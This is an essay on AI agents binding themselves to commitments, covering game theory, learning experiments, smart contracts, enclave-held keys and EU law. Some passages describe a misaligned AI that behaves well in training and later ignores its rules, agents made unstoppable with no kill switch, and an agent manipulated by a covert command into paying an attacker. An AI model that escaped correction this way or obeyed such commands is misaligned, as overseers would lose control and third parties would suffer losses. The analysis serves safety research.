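According to the commitment-race argument, agents might bind themselves early because they see an advantage in committing first. The arms race between assistants adds a commercial reason. Even if an assistant never recognized that advantage, its developer could sell more copies by making it commit quickly, because users would notice that they got their way more often.

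The harm a locked-in mistake could do depends on what the agent controls. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a nuclear submarine's warning system, where an automatic response to a false alarm could be disastrous. They also warn that when many agents have made commitments that depend on one another, a few of those commitments could set off a cascade. The argument for limits is therefore much stronger for agents that control weapons, large sums of money or critical infrastructure than for assistants that only shop or book restaurants. But agents that can't bind themselves also lose some useful forms of cooperation, and whether the limits would do more good than harm depends largely on the size of such losses.

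### Would aligned and capable AI avoid these mistakes anyway?

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want, so it might seem unlikely to start a ruinous conflict, which they would not want. Clifton and colleagues examine this by considering "unendorsed conflict", which the human principal would have rejected on reflection when deploying the AI. An aligned AI would end up in such a conflict only if it either bargained badly or misunderstood its principal's wishes, and consulting the principal also failed to prevent the conflict.

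The AI might misjudge how bad its principal would consider a particular conflict, or how the principal would want to approach a difficult bargaining problem. For example, it could know exactly how much its principal values every possible division of a resource and still not know whether the principal would prefer the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard of fairness. The principal may never have thought about it. Consultation could often settle such questions, but there may be no time for it, or the principal may give a bad answer. Since a conflict would require both the AI's misjudgment and a failure of consultation, a rule that ensured good consultation could prevent one even if the AI remained a poor bargainer.

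Greater capability would remove some causes of conflict. Game theorists have shown that if agents know each other's payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can use a shared lottery to settle matters, any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be reached in an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy on its own. But rational agents may still aim for different equilibria and clash, like two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this miscoordination, and it can happen even if neither side has reasoned incorrectly.

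Researchers at the Center found a similar problem in experiments with simple learning agents. They used an algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its actions will affect what the other learns. They paired agents from separate training runs to represent AI systems from different developers. These agents could still cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a repeated game much like Rita and Robert's choice of restaurant, in which both sides want to agree but prefer different agreements, they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than some available alternative. Because the agents were far simpler than current AI models, these experiments are better evidence of how miscoordination can arise than of how often it would occur in modern systems.

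Another objection is that people could leave the problem to later AI systems. If assistants become aligned and highly capable, they could study bargaining much faster than human researchers. Clifton and colleagues therefore recommend giving less priority to questions that can wait for such assistants. But the Center's researchers have given several reasons not to leave everything until then. AI systems might become irreversibly misaligned before they could help much with research. Competition might push developers to build very capable systems without first building weaker ones to assist them. Even if the first assistants were aligned, they might have to bargain over the design of their successors, so they would already need to know how to bargain well.

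In 2025 DiGiovanni replied that some decisions depend on judgements that nobody can clearly verify, such as what makes a belief rational or which decision theory is best. Developers can train an AI to predict events by comparing its predictions with what happens, but they have no such test for these judgements, which help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake. An AI could therefore excel at everything people can test and still make these judgements in a way that its developers would reject on reflection.

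He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an aligned AI that is as capable as possible at everything people can test. The first copy puts the chance that certain distant superintelligences make decisions as it does at 0.213. When the second copy asks why it trusts its methods, the first answers that they have worked well before. The second objects that the first uses those same methods to judge what works. They consider asking more copies, but they are already copies meant to settle the question. They then turn to the recorded views of their developers, intending to idealise them, and find that they don't know what "idealise" means.

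In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI binds itself to do whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted. It defines wisdom partly in terms of its current Bayesian approach to probability, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. Later it comes to reject that approach. It is now wiser by its own standards, but it can't act on what it has learned because its commitment still uses the old definition.

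This reply makes it harder to assume that capable AI systems will sort out bargaining on their own, but it doesn't show that people would make these judgements better. DiGiovanni notes that chance events may determine which humans the AI systems defer to, if they defer to any. His reply therefore supports keeping commitments revocable more than it supports leaving binding precommitments to humans. People or AI systems can correct a mistake if the commitment is revocable, whereas a binding precommitment could lock in a mistake made by humans. DiGiovanni also points out that some irreversible decisions are not urgent, so delaying them does little harm. In a commitment race, however, a party that waits stands to lose a lot.

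In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported anecdotal evidence that most current models were poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background. It thought the range of tasks models could help with might soon grow quickly, and was already preparing to hand some of its less urgent research questions to AI assistants. Even those who doubt that AI systems will solve the problem by default therefore expect them to do part of the work.

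### Would limits set now affect later systems?

Developers can apply limits only to current systems, which more capable ones will replace. An early system that helps train its successors might pass on its approach to commitments, which is part of the hope behind the overseer's manual. Developers might also keep using training methods that don't favour inflexibility. Both routes are less reliable if an AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

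A misaligned AI might behave well during training only because doing so serves its own goals, which researchers call "playing the training game". It could follow the manual perfectly while people could still correct it, then ignore it. Clifton and colleagues concede that it seems difficult to steer how a misaligned AGI would behave in a conflict. They think it would be easier to make an AI less inclined to seek conflict in general than to teach it a particular way of bargaining, such as reasoning more cautiously about commitments, which is what the manual is meant to teach.

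They are more hopeful about broad changes because an AI may acquire its misaligned goals before it starts playing the training game, and training up to that point could still influence those goals. They imagine overseers training several AI systems together to protect vaults, and keeping whichever earns the most reward. A system could then gain by harming its rivals. If two systems would each normally score 10, one could give up 1 point to make the other lose 3, and win by 9 to 7. Repeatedly selecting systems this way may produce ones that want to harm others, whatever their other goals. Overseers could remove this incentive by not making systems compete for reward, without needing to predict exactly what goals the systems would acquire.

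A similar process could favour inflexible commitments. If an agent trains mostly against opponents that give in to anyone who can't back down, it will do best by becoming unable to back down. Developers might avoid this by including opponents that refuse unreasonable demands. Clifton and colleagues present such training as a direction for research and have not shown that its effects would last. Even a misaligned AI with no particular liking for conflict might lock in a demand if it expected the other side to yield.

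Developers could instead use limits that don't depend on the AI's goals. An agent that never holds the keys to its principal's funds can't lock the money in a smart contract. Such a limit would work only until the AI obtained the keys or persuaded someone to use them on its behalf. Limits set now are therefore most likely to help while AI systems are capable enough to make dangerous commitments but people still control the money, contracts and equipment those commitments would require.

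## What a revocable agent gives up

An agent that can't bind itself loses some forms of cooperation. It may also be unable to make promises that others will rely on, and political scientists count that inability among the causes of war. And it may have to accept worse terms from agents that can still bind themselves.

### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and may gain by misrepresenting it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain settlement to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it.

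Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

The problem also arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently reduce the income to 80 a year and give all of it to the winner. A makes demands, and B can only accept them or go to war. A's chance of winning a war is 30 per cent this year and 50 per cent from next year on. If B attacks now, it can expect 56 a year. If it waits, war will be worth only 40 a year to B, so A will demand everything above that. B therefore attacks now, unless it cares mainly about the first year. War leaves A with an average of 24 a year. Both would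 do better if B got 58 every year and A got 42, but A would have no reason to keep to that split once it was stronger.

A binding promise from A would prevent the war. Fearon points out that a binding threat from B to fight later could also prevent it. If B bound itself to fight next year rather than accept less than 58, A would choose peace, which would give it 42, over war, which would give it an average of 40.

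B's threat would fail if A's chance of winning rose to 70 per cent, because A could then expect 56 from war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power is too large for any credible agreement to prevent war. If A's chance of winning rises by s and war destroys a share w of the income, patient parties will fight when

s(1 − w) > w.

If war destroys a fifth of the income, this means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. The amount B could get by fighting now plus the amount A could get by fighting later is then more than there is to share. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars that start because striking first is an advantage, and wars over territory that would make its owner much stronger.

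Fearon argues that commitment problems can help to explain long wars. Private information explains them poorly, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon is more cautious about particular cases. He doubts that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power caused the war in 1914 by itself, but he thinks it made them more willing to risk one.

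An AI system whose abilities were growing quickly could be in A's position. If its principal could cancel any of its commitments, B would have little reason to trust its promise to keep accepting 42. Letting only B cancel, as with an ordinary promise, would do no harm. How much an agent gives up by keeping its commitments revocable therefore depends on who can revoke them and whether there is a sheriff to enforce them. Two shopping agents whose principals can sue each other need self-enforcing promises much less than two agents that no court can reach.

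### Programs that read each other

Commitment can also produce cooperation where there is no threat of war. In the earlier example of the two bank robbers, a pledge to keep silent if and only if the partner does reduces both sentences from eleven years to two. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how such a pledge could be made in software. Each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

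If both robbers submit this program, the texts match and both keep silent. If one submits anything else, the other's program gives evidence against him, and he serves at least eleven years. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games, including those with more than two players. Programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others were trying to minimize that player's payoff. The others' programs punish any player who submits a different program.

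Comparing texts is a crude test, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that depend on this test "very brittle". They instead study programs that run each other, so that programs that act the same are treated the same. Another design, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a more practical method, in which language models interpret each other's code approximately.

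All these methods require that neither side can swap its program after reading the other's. A robber who could would switch to a program that talks, and would serve one year while his partner served twelve. But the programs only have to stay fixed from the exchange until they have run. A principal could keep the right to withdraw a program before the exchange, or to replace it after it has run, without undermining cooperation. In these cases, a rule that let agents lock themselves in briefly would sacrifice much less cooperation than one that required every commitment to be revocable at all times.

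### What the folk theorem guarantees

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves the most general result of this kind, which covers two-player games with a finite number of options. Each player can choose a device that acts for them and responds to the other player's device, or use no device at all. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who is always aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably.

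According to the theorem, if the set of devices is rich enough, any average payoffs that the game allows are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure alone. In one of the paper's games, two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Whatever one player does, the other does better by fighting, so without devices both fight and get 2 each. With devices, they can bind themselves to a lottery over who gives way, which gives each of them 5 on average.

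The two players don't need a neutral party to run the lottery. Each can secretly choose the number 1 or 2, and the first player wins if the numbers match. But the loser gets nothing by giving way and could get 2 by fighting, so if the loser could cancel after the draw, both players would fight and be back to 2 each.

The theorem doesn't rule out miscoordination, since the players could also settle on 8 for one and 2 for the other, or on 2 each. Kalai and colleagues suggest non-binding talk can help, for example when a buyer and a seller agree on which of an estate agent's many contracts to sign.

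The devices are also idealised. Each must respond to the other's design, and carelessly written commitments may contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a similar result for agents with private information, but the agents need another device that lets them reveal that information on agreed conditions.

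### The cost of restraining only one side

An agent that can't commit also loses bargaining power. Game theorists study this by comparing a game in which both players choose at once with one in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those she could get in equilibrium if both chose at once. The result assumes only one player can lead, so it doesn't apply when both try to commit first.

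According to *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, a leader who can make only certain commitments may get less than she would if both sides chose at once. This doesn't happen if the permitted commitments divide her options into separate ranges, such as price bands. A rule that bans only some commitments could therefore leave an agent worse off than a complete ban, depending on which commitments it allows.

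The earlier model of dividing a pie of 100 shows what an agent would lose under a ban. Suppose a conflict destroys the pie but does no further damage, and everyone knows A can't lock in a demand. B can then safely lock in its own demand, and A has to take what is left.

| Demand | No ban | Ban on A only | Ban on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |
| 80 | 32 each | A gets 20, B gets 80 | 50 each |

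Banning only A prevents every conflict, so the total rises to 100 from 96 or 64. But B gets all of the increase and part of what A would have received. With a demand of 80, B gets 48 more than in a race and A gets 12 less. If each side also lost a further 50 in a conflict, the ban would hurt A more, leaving it with 20 instead of 41, because fear of conflict would have made B more cautious in a race.

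This makes it hard to persuade developers to adopt the limits. Suppose A and B come from different developers, each of which wants its own agent to do well, and the demand is 80. Each developer does better by leaving its agent free, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the other restrains its agent, and 32 instead of 20 if the other doesn't. Both therefore leave their agents free and get 32 each, when they could have had 50 each by restraining them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the developers, and one way out is for each to commit to restraining its agents if the other does the same.

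A developer could avoid this loss by keeping the restriction secret. If B didn't know about the ban, it would still lock in a demand only 60 per cent of the time, and A would get 32 by always waiting, the same as in the race. But a developer can't use a secret restriction to persuade a rival to adopt one, and other agents might eventually notice that A never locks in a demand.

A probably loses more in the model than a revocable agent would in an ordinary market, because A can't switch to another partner. A shopper's agent that meets a seller with a fixed, unreasonable price can try another seller. The loss is likely to be greatest where the parties have to deal with each other, as neighbouring countries do.

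### Experiments with agents that can commit

Experiments with learning agents give some idea of how much commitment helps. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. Before a game began, one agent could propose a contract that would transfer reward between agents depending on what they did. The contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any player who defects must transfer 1.5 of reward to the other.

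| Choices | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

The contract changes each player's best choice from defecting to cooperating, and both have reason to accept it because they will get −1 instead of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, the agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract can pay agents for each piece of rubbish they remove. In another, an ambulance can pay the cars ahead to let it through. With contracts, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma achieved the best possible total at every group size. In the three most complex games, a training method designed to help agents explore different contracts did at least as well as a single controller directing all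 the agents, except in a two-agent game where the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way.

These agents could still defect if they paid the fine, so their commitments were more like contracts with a penalty than irrevocable commitments. This suggests that agents could keep much of the benefit under a rule that banned only irrevocable commitments. In theory, though, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain, because the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off. If several agents can make proposals, the total gain may also be smaller than the best possible.

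In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues' *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their plans. If any agent refuses, they all choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. In a game where agents contribute to a common fund, groups of two, three, five and ten agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

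Another of their games required a longer commitment. In each round, an agent could give way, losing 1 so that the other gained 2. A one-round deal could not benefit both agents, but agents that could commit for several rounds learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round. This arrangement would collapse if either could cancel freely, because an agent that had just gained 2 would do better to leave before its turn to give way.

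Zhu and colleagues also tried Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma it led to mutual defection. They attribute this to the lack of hand-designed contracts for the agents to choose from. The benefits of commitment may therefore depend on someone choosing suitable contracts in advance. Zhu and colleagues' own agents could not race to commit first, because no commitment took effect until everyone had agreed. The results support commitments made by mutual consent, but they don't show what agents would do if they could bind themselves alone.

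Language models can now play the kind of game that Tennenholtz described. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand other players' code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

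The researchers then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. They told some agents only to maximise their score, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents to deceive when it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

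Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their score always displaced the other two types.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs relied on it most at the start and later responded mainly to the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move and doesn't require access to any code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to settle on cooperation. Since the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten rounds, any benefit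 from commitment came from binding themselves for only ten rounds at a time.

In all three sets of experiments, the researchers' own software enforced the commitments perfectly and at no cost to the agents. Agents that deal with strangers outside a laboratory can't count on such enforcement.

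## Binding through smart contracts and locked hardware

Smart contracts can enforce an agreement between strangers without a court. They run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep synchronised. To use a smart contract, an agent needs a wallet, which stores the secret key that authorises payments from its account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes ready-made tools that give agents wallets and let them publish their own contracts. Some developers also use secure hardware to prevent themselves from accessing an agent's keys.

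### How a deposit binds an agent

An agent writes a smart contract and publishes it on a blockchain, or picks one already there, and then sends money to it. The agent's key no longer controls the money, which now moves only as the code directs. Unless the code allows early withdrawal, neither the agent nor its principal can get the money back until the condition for its release is met.

Suppose an agent is selling a database licence that is worth $6,000 to its principal and $10,000 to the only buyer, who needs it within 90 days. The agent deposits $3,000 in a contract and sets a minimum price of $9,000. If it sells for at least that much, or doesn't sell within the 90 days, the contract returns the deposit. If it accepts less, the contract sends the deposit to an address for which nobody has the key, so the money can't be recovered.

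Without the deposit, an offer of $7,000 would be worth accepting, because it is $1,000 more than the licence is worth to the principal. With the deposit in place, accepting that offer would forfeit the deposit and leave the principal with only $4,000. The buyer can work this out from the contract, and is better off paying $9,000 than going without the licence.

The deposit works much like the bet that Schelling's house buyer made, and a smaller deposit would bind the agent less firmly. If it were $1,000, the buyer could offer $7,100, and the agent would accept because its principal would still come out $100 ahead after losing the deposit. To hold out for $9,000, the agent has to risk at least $3,000. The seller in Schelling's example could pay the holder of the bet to cancel it, but the agent's deposit would go to an address with no owner, so the buyer has nobody to pay.

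The contract can still be evaded because it can respond only to payments on its own blockchain, unless a data feed, called an oracle, supplies other information. The buyer could pay the full $9,000 and get $2,000 back by bank transfer. The contract would register a $9,000 sale and return the deposit, although the real price was $7,000. The buyer would have to trust the seller to send the refund, but the two of them could write a second contract to guarantee it. Two parties may therefore be able to get around a commitment that is irrevocable in code, and here both would gain by doing so.

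The same device can make a promise credible. The buyer's agent could deposit $9,000 in a contract that pays the seller as soon as the licence reaches the buyer's account. The seller could then hand over the licence without worrying about payment.

Locking up money in a contract can also make a threat credible. Suppose a supplier wants a customer to accept a higher price. Continuing at the old price is worth $4,000 to the supplier, so it would normally back down if the customer refused. Its agent deposits $5,000 in a contract that destroys the money if the supplier makes another delivery at the old price. Backing down would now leave the supplier $1,000 worse off than ending the relationship, so the threat is credible. The code for the promise and the threat could look very similar, so a ban on locking up money in contracts would prevent both.

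### What makes a contract immutable, and what restores an exit

Every computer that fully takes part in the network keeps a copy of the contract and runs it for itself. Someone who altered one copy would only put that computer out of step with the others. But as Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, explain, this makes a contract permanent only if its code doesn't say otherwise. Programmers can build in an exit in several ways:

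- **Upgradeable code:** The contract that holds the money looks up its rules in a second contract. An administrator can direct it to a different second contract and so replace the rules.
- **Pause function:** A particular key holder can stop the contract from taking in or paying out money.
- **Timelock:** The contract waits for a fixed period before it carries out a request. This gives people time to react, although it only helps if one of them has the power to cancel.
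- **Shared keys:** The contract obeys an instruction only if enough key holders sign it, such as two out of three.

Whether an exit weakens a commitment depends on who controls the exit. The table applies four arrangements to the buyer's promise to pay $9,000 on delivery and to the seller's minimum price of $9,000.

| Who can change the contract | Buyer's promise to pay | Seller's minimum price |
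|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Holds | Holds |
| Whoever made the deposit, at any time | Fails | Fails |
| Whoever made the deposit, after a 90-day timelock | Holds for 90 days | Holds for 90 days |
| Buyer and seller, if both sign | Holds | Fails, because the buyer will gladly sign |

In the last row, the seller won't agree to cancel the buyer's promise unless it has something to gain. But the buyer would be happy to cancel the seller's minimum price, returning the two to an ordinary negotiation. Requiring both signatures for an exit preserves promises and weakens attempts to force the other side to concede. The timelock in the third row works like the absent board in Schelling's example, because the principal can't change the contract until the negotiation is over.

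Anyone can check the code for exits, but it is harder to tell who controls them. Marino and Juels point out that blockchain accounts usually carry no names. A contract that needs three signatures is no safeguard if all three accounts belong to the same agent. An exit also disappears if the only administrator of an upgradeable contract destroys the key, which can happen long after the contract was approved.

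The choice of currency can provide another exit. Some companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, can freeze or confiscate them. If the seller's agent had made its deposit in such a token, the issuer would have some power over the money even if the contract had no exit. Marino and Juels doubt that these controls are very effective, since stablecoins remain popular with money launderers.

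### The DAO fork

A community can also reverse what its software was supposed to make permanent. In 2016, investors put about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, a smart contract that served as an investment fund without managers. The investors would vote on what to finance. In June, an attacker discovered that the contract paid out money before updating the balance, and withdrew the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

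The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. Some wanted to recover the money. Others thought that the attacker had only used the contract as written, and that reversing the result would defeat the purpose of a blockchain. In July, most of the network switched to a new version of the software, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. Some users refused to switch, so the blockchain split in two, which is called a fork. The attacker's gains were not reversed on the other branch, Ethereum Classic.

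Whether The DAO's payments were irrevocable therefore depended on what thousands of people chose to do. Marino and Juels acknowledge that such rollbacks weaken their claim that blockchain transactions are irreversible. But relying on a rollback would be unwise. The DAO held a large share of all ether, and its waiting period happened to leave enough time for a fork. In November 2017, a user froze more than 500,000 ether by accidentally destroying code that hundreds of wallets from the company Parity depended on. Ethereum's users did not adopt a proposal to release the ether.

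A blockchain network is unlikely to fork to reverse an agent's $3,000 deposit. A fork also changes only the blockchain's own records. It could return money that an agent had paid to have someone's computer systems attacked, but it couldn't undo the attack.

### Who commits first on a blockchain

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues for using blockchains to help AI agents cooperate. Much research on cooperation between agents assumes a trustworthy mediator, but a mediator may have interests of its own. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who can see them could add a fake bid of $99 and collect an extra $39. Blockchains reduce the need to trust any one mediator, and trading programs already use them in contests worth millions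 or billions of dollars.

However, someone still has to decide the order in which transactions take effect. On a blockchain, this is the block producer, who assembles the next batch of transactions. A producer who sees that an agent is about to make a large purchase can buy first and profit when the price rises. Such profits are called maximal extractable value.

In a commitment race, a public blockchain helps an agent that wants to commit first, because everyone can see its commitment and when it took effect. But if two agents send incompatible demands at about the same time, the block producer may decide which comes first, and could sell that position. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for the advantage of committing first. An agent might, for instance, flood the network with messages so that its rival's commitment doesn't get through. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers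 should study and test these commitment devices more, and they don't propose limiting them.

It is also hard to prove that an agent is running the program it committed to. Cryptography can prove it, but in 2023 doing so made a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run on an ordinary processor. Most systems instead watched for cheating and punished it afterwards. This fails if an agent can gain more from cheating once than it would lose in penalties, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents of this general kind that caused losses of $20 million.

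### Keys that no human holds

Secure hardware is a more efficient way to prove what an agent is running. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting anyone, even the computer's owner, read or alter it. The chip can sign a digital fingerprint of the program, which outsiders can compare with the published code.

In the licence example, the smart contract stops the agent from getting its deposit back. An enclave that holds the agent's keys instead stops the agent's makers from taking its money or overruling its payments, but the agent itself can still change its mind. If the agent makes an immutable deposit from a wallet in an enclave, nobody can stop the deposit beforehand or reverse it afterwards. An enclave can also lock the agent's own program, which is a form of self-modification.

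The agent TEE_HEE is a working example. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to *truth of AI Agent* by the enclave company Phala. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how a team from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, gave the agent sole control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The team gave the enclave the logins for the X account and an email account. Software in the enclave changed both passwords to ones the team never saw, then removed any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all existing sessions. It also generated the wallet's key, which never left the enclave.

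The team kept two ways to intervene: the software revealed the account passwords to an administrator after seven days, and the team could switch off the machine at any time. But Nous Research describes no similar release for the wallet's key. Switching off the machine would have stopped the agent without giving anyone access to its ether. Turning off an agent may thus make its commitments harder to cancel if no one else can sign for them.

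TEE_HEE's independence also had technical limits. Its language model ran on an outside service, so the enclave could prove which program was running the account but not that the model's answers were genuine. Users of an enclave must also trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) acknowledges.

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people working in the field and studied ten recorded talks for *Trustless Autonomy*, to find out why people build such agents. They call the agents self-sovereign, meaning that an agent holds its own keys and makes decisions that nobody can override. The main motive was trust. Investors may worry that the people behind an agent will sell its assets and disappear, and one developer said that this couldn't happen if only the agent held the keys. The makers give up control to make their promise to investors credible. That is a good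 reason to give it up, but doing so also removes the safeguard of being able to override the agent.

Hu and colleagues found that these agents have no kill switch by default. One developer said it was very difficult to have one inside an enclave unless it had been deliberately built in. But a kill switch leaves people in control, so investors again have to trust those people. The interviews also give reason to doubt the agents' judgement. In an experiment called Spore.fun, where agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, attackers repeatedly posted about a token until one agent believed that it owned it. An agent so easily misled could also make an irrevocable commitment based on false information.

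Accounts differ on how hard these agents are to stop. Hu and Rong write that even the people who launch agents on platforms such as Spore.fun can't terminate them. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun did have a kill switch, which shut down an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks. This switch wouldn't stop an agent with a rising token, however dangerous its commitments were. Another developer said that most agents would collapse without their data feeds or the outside services they use. Hu and Rong describe a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", based on how well the underlying technology resists intervention.

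*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents may soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation. Hyperdimensional's commentary *on the loose* predicts that some agents will move between computers. Switching off one machine would not stop such an agent.

Designers can also use enclaves to keep people in control. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services in which an enclave keeps the key away from the agent and signs only payments that meet the owner's rules. One design for an agent's Bitcoin wallet lets a group of human administrators take over after about 24 hours if the enclave fails. Enclaves could also help inventors sell unpatented ideas, which a buyer can't be made to forget if the deal falls through. Two agents could examine the idea inside an enclave that releases nothing unless they agree on a price.

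### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts let AI agents cause new kinds of harm. They call the first kind "autonomy", because no bank or government can easily halt an agent's transactions or remove a contract it has published. The second is "anonymity", because it may be impossible to tell which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is involved at all. The third is "automaticity", because a contract's guarantee of payment makes it easier for an agent to recruit helpers, including criminals.

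They illustrate all three with an imaginary agent instructed to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme, and people continue to lose money to it after the agent has shut down. The agent also bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a second contract that offers a reward for killing them. This contract could pay an assassin long after the agent is gone. As with an automatic retaliation system, nobody would be left to persuade or bargain with.

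The real cases they describe are much less dramatic. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of ether after the attacker covertly gave it a command. Both agents made payments they couldn't reverse, but neither bound its future choices. The cases are still relevant to commitments, since an agent that can send the wrong amount to a stranger can also lock up the wrong amount in a contract. They are weaker evidence that agents will choose to bind themselves to gain an advantage.

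Marino and Juels want researchers to test agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, and to investigate spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts. They recommend applying these controls only to agents, because other blockchain users would probably object. This may be hard when nobody can tell which accounts belong to agents. Marino and Juels do not call for a ban.

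In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) favor developing both devices that enforce agents' commitments and "rollbacks" that undo agents' actions. These can conflict, since a rollback that one side controls can undo what the device was meant to guarantee. The paper doesn't say which should come first, but one reason to start with rollbacks is that, as it notes, they are useful immediately, even if few people adopt them, whereas commitment devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements.

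### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

EU law already requires a way to stop some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, adopted in 2023, applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements and requires "safe termination and interruption". Each contract must include functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, and there must be a way to prevent it from carrying out further transactions, partly to prevent accidental ones. The article does not require a way to reverse transactions that have already taken place.

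The vendor of an application that uses smart contracts must check that the contracts meet the requirements and sign a declaration that they do. If there is no vendor, this duty falls on anyone who deploys the contracts for others as part of their business. Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts vendors that develop contracts only for their own internal use. It also states that the power to interrupt or end a contract implies the consent of both parties.

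Article 36 would not cover the database seller's deposit, because that contract enforces a minimum price and doesn't itself share any data. It also would not cover most of the contracts that worry Marino and Juels. But it has two features that would be useful in a wider rule. First, it makes an identifiable business responsible, so it doesn't matter that an AI agent can't be sued. Second, an exit that needs both parties' consent would let agents keep making firm promises while weakening contracts like the seller's minimum price.

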